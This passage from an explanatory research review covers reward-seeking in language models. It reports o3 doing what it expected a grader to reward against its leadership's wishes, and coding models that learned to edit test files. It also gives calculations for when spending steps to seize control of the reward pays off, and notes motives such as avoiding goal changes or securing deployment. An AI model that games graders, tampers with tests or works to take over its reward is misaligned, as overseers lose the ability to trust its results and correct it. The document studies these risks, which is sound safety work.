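In both columns, the late version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, against the leadership's wishes. In the second column this made it more honest, so a reward-seeker can behave very well while it believes that good behaviour earns reward. Its rate of 87% when it believed that only finishing mattered was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so this was roughly its default behaviour. The early and late versions also differed greatly in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify figures in a report to regulators.

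#### Models trained to exploit their rewards

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a weakness in the grading. Both had learned to edit the files containing the tests instead of solving the problems. On short programming problems, the average grader gap for one feature of style rose as follows:

| Model | Before this training | After it |
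|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files. If the models had learned only to do that, it would not explain why they became more responsive to a grader's preferences for particular quotation marks or loops. They seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders, as one would expect from Byrnes's account when a faulty grader rewards bad work. Redwood's researchers also had the impression, before comparing it with these figures, that gpt-oss-120b had taken to reward-seeking more readily than Kimi. However, the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to Kimi, a Chinese model.

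#### What kind of seeking is this?

These experiments are good evidence against the view that reward only produces fixed habits. A model with only fixed habits wouldn't change its coding style or break a promise because it had read something new about its grader. o3's sensitivity to such information also grew during training, though this is one run of one model, and the tasks were short. Training a model on millions of words of fiction might also change it in unintended ways.

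These results don't show why the models side with the grader. A model may want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both kinds of model would have the same grader gap. One could try to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about the grader's power. If a model stopped caring about a grader's preferences once it believed the grader could no longer affect its future, it probably wanted approval as a means.

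Seeking approval also falls short of wireheading. A student who writes whatever the examiner likes wants a high mark, but hasn't broken into the office to change it. The o3 models that broke their promises still finished the task they predicted the grader would score. Redwood's two models came closer to wireheading, since they altered the tests that determined their reward. A large grader gap doesn't show whether a model would go further and overwrite the reward itself, given the chance.

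### Awareness of graders in newer models

Anthropic has looked for similar behaviour in models newer than o3. Its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The tool often detected thoughts about a grader in coding episodes where the model had written nothing about one. Usually the model only seemed to register that something would grade its work, but occasionally it seemed to be considering how to exploit this. Both became more common during training, mainly on tasks where Anthropic considered the grader easy to exploit. Anthropic took these measurements on a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released.

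The researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with graders. The model earned less reward and changed how it presented its work. It less often flagged small decisions as judgement calls, pointed out its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions, but its code stayed much the same. So thoughts about the grader affected the model's behaviour, but in this case mostly superficially. These thoughts were also much rarer when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work.

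Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, suggests that this awareness doesn't always increase with training. It counts how often the model wrote about a grader that its instructions hadn't mentioned. The model did so in most long coding episodes from the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed roughly constant. These thoughts must therefore have come from an earlier stage of training. That weakens one of Turner's arguments as applied to language models, because the model already had plenty of thoughts about graders for reinforcement learning on these tasks to strengthen.

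The flat rate doesn't contradict the o3 result. Mythos 5.1's rate measures how often the model mentions a grader, while the grader gap measures how much a model's behaviour depends on one. A model could mention graders equally often throughout training and still act increasingly to please them. It could also mention them constantly without changing its behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't think most of the episodes it counted involved any attempt to exploit the grader.

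### Return and the length of an episode

If a model does seek reward, its behaviour depends on which rewards it counts. Training algorithms have a discount factor of their own. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens each action in proportion to its return, which Redwood Research writes as:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. The formula is the same as the one for the hedonist's utility, with reward in place of pleasure. If three steps bring rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and γ is 0.9, the returns on the three actions are 8.1, 9 and 10. But the developers choose this γ, and it needn't match how far ahead the trained model looks.

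Mallen distinguishes a model that seeks reward on the whole episode, meaning a set of actions that share a reward, from one that seeks return on its current action. Suppose a model gathers data and then writes a report. Careful data-gathering earns 1 at the first step and leads to 5 at the second, while rushed work earns 2 and then 3. A model that sought the total reward for the episode would be careful, since 6 is more than 5. A model that sought only a high return on the first action would rush if 2 + 3γ was more than 1 + 5γ, where γ is the discount factor, which happens when γ is below 0.5.

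Developers usually train language models with a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return for every action in the episode is that reward. The two kinds of model would behave identically throughout such training, so the training could produce either.

If tampering with the reward took many actions, a model that cares about the whole episode would have a reason to use its early actions to prepare. A model that chooses each action only for that action's own return might not, because an early action would benefit only if the model shared the reward with it after gaining control, and by then the model may have no reason to. Mallen thinks this could make such models safer but doesn't find it very reassuring, because sharing would take almost nothing away from the later actions.

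The length of the episode matters for a similar reason. Suppose a model earns 0.6 a step by honest work. It could instead spend 50 steps earning nothing while it gains control of its reward, and then earn 1 a step. Over an episode of N steps, tampering is better when:

N − 50 > 0.6N

N > 125

Tampering earns less than honest work in an episode of 100 steps (50 versus 60), but more in an episode of 200 steps (150 versus 120). If the episode never ended and the model discounted later rewards, tampering would be better only if γ⁵⁰ were above 0.6, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.99.

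Only a patient agent tampers in this case, because the loss comes before the gain. Patience had the opposite effect in the case of the electrode that kills half its users each year, which a patient agent declined because the pleasure came first and the loss later.

The model's behaviour depends on how long it believes its episode is. If it expects a reward after finishing one small task, it has little time to do anything drastic. If it treats its whole period of use as a single episode, it has much more time, and the same reason to protect its reward as Ring and Orseau's survival agent had to protect its program. An episode also needn't coincide with a conversation. If a model gets a separate reward for checking its own work, the checking is a separate episode, and a model that cares only about the current episode gains nothing by hiding its earlier mistakes.

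A reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict in ordinary use, when there may be no reward at all. Some developers may continue to train their models during use. Otherwise, Mallen suggests, the model may act as though it were still in training, since a model that stopped doing so whenever it thought training was over would sometimes be wrong and lose reward.

To test whether a model seeks reward, developers can give it full control of its training inside a sealed system, tell it truthfully that they have done so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Mallen calls this an honest test. A model that cared only about reward in the current episode should do so, even if it knew that the developers would then decide not to use it. The main difficulty is that the model may not believe what the developers tell it.

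A model that counted later episodes might refuse the offer. Suppose a model that accepts gets a reward of 1 and is then replaced by its developers, while a model that refuses gets 0.6 in this episode and every later one. If the model gives each episode γ times the weight of the one before, refusing is worth 0.6/(1 − γ), so it refuses when γ is above 0.4. A model that wanted above all to be deployed would refuse too. Accepting therefore shows that a model will wirehead, but refusing doesn't show that it is indifferent to reward, because it may want more reward than the test can offer.
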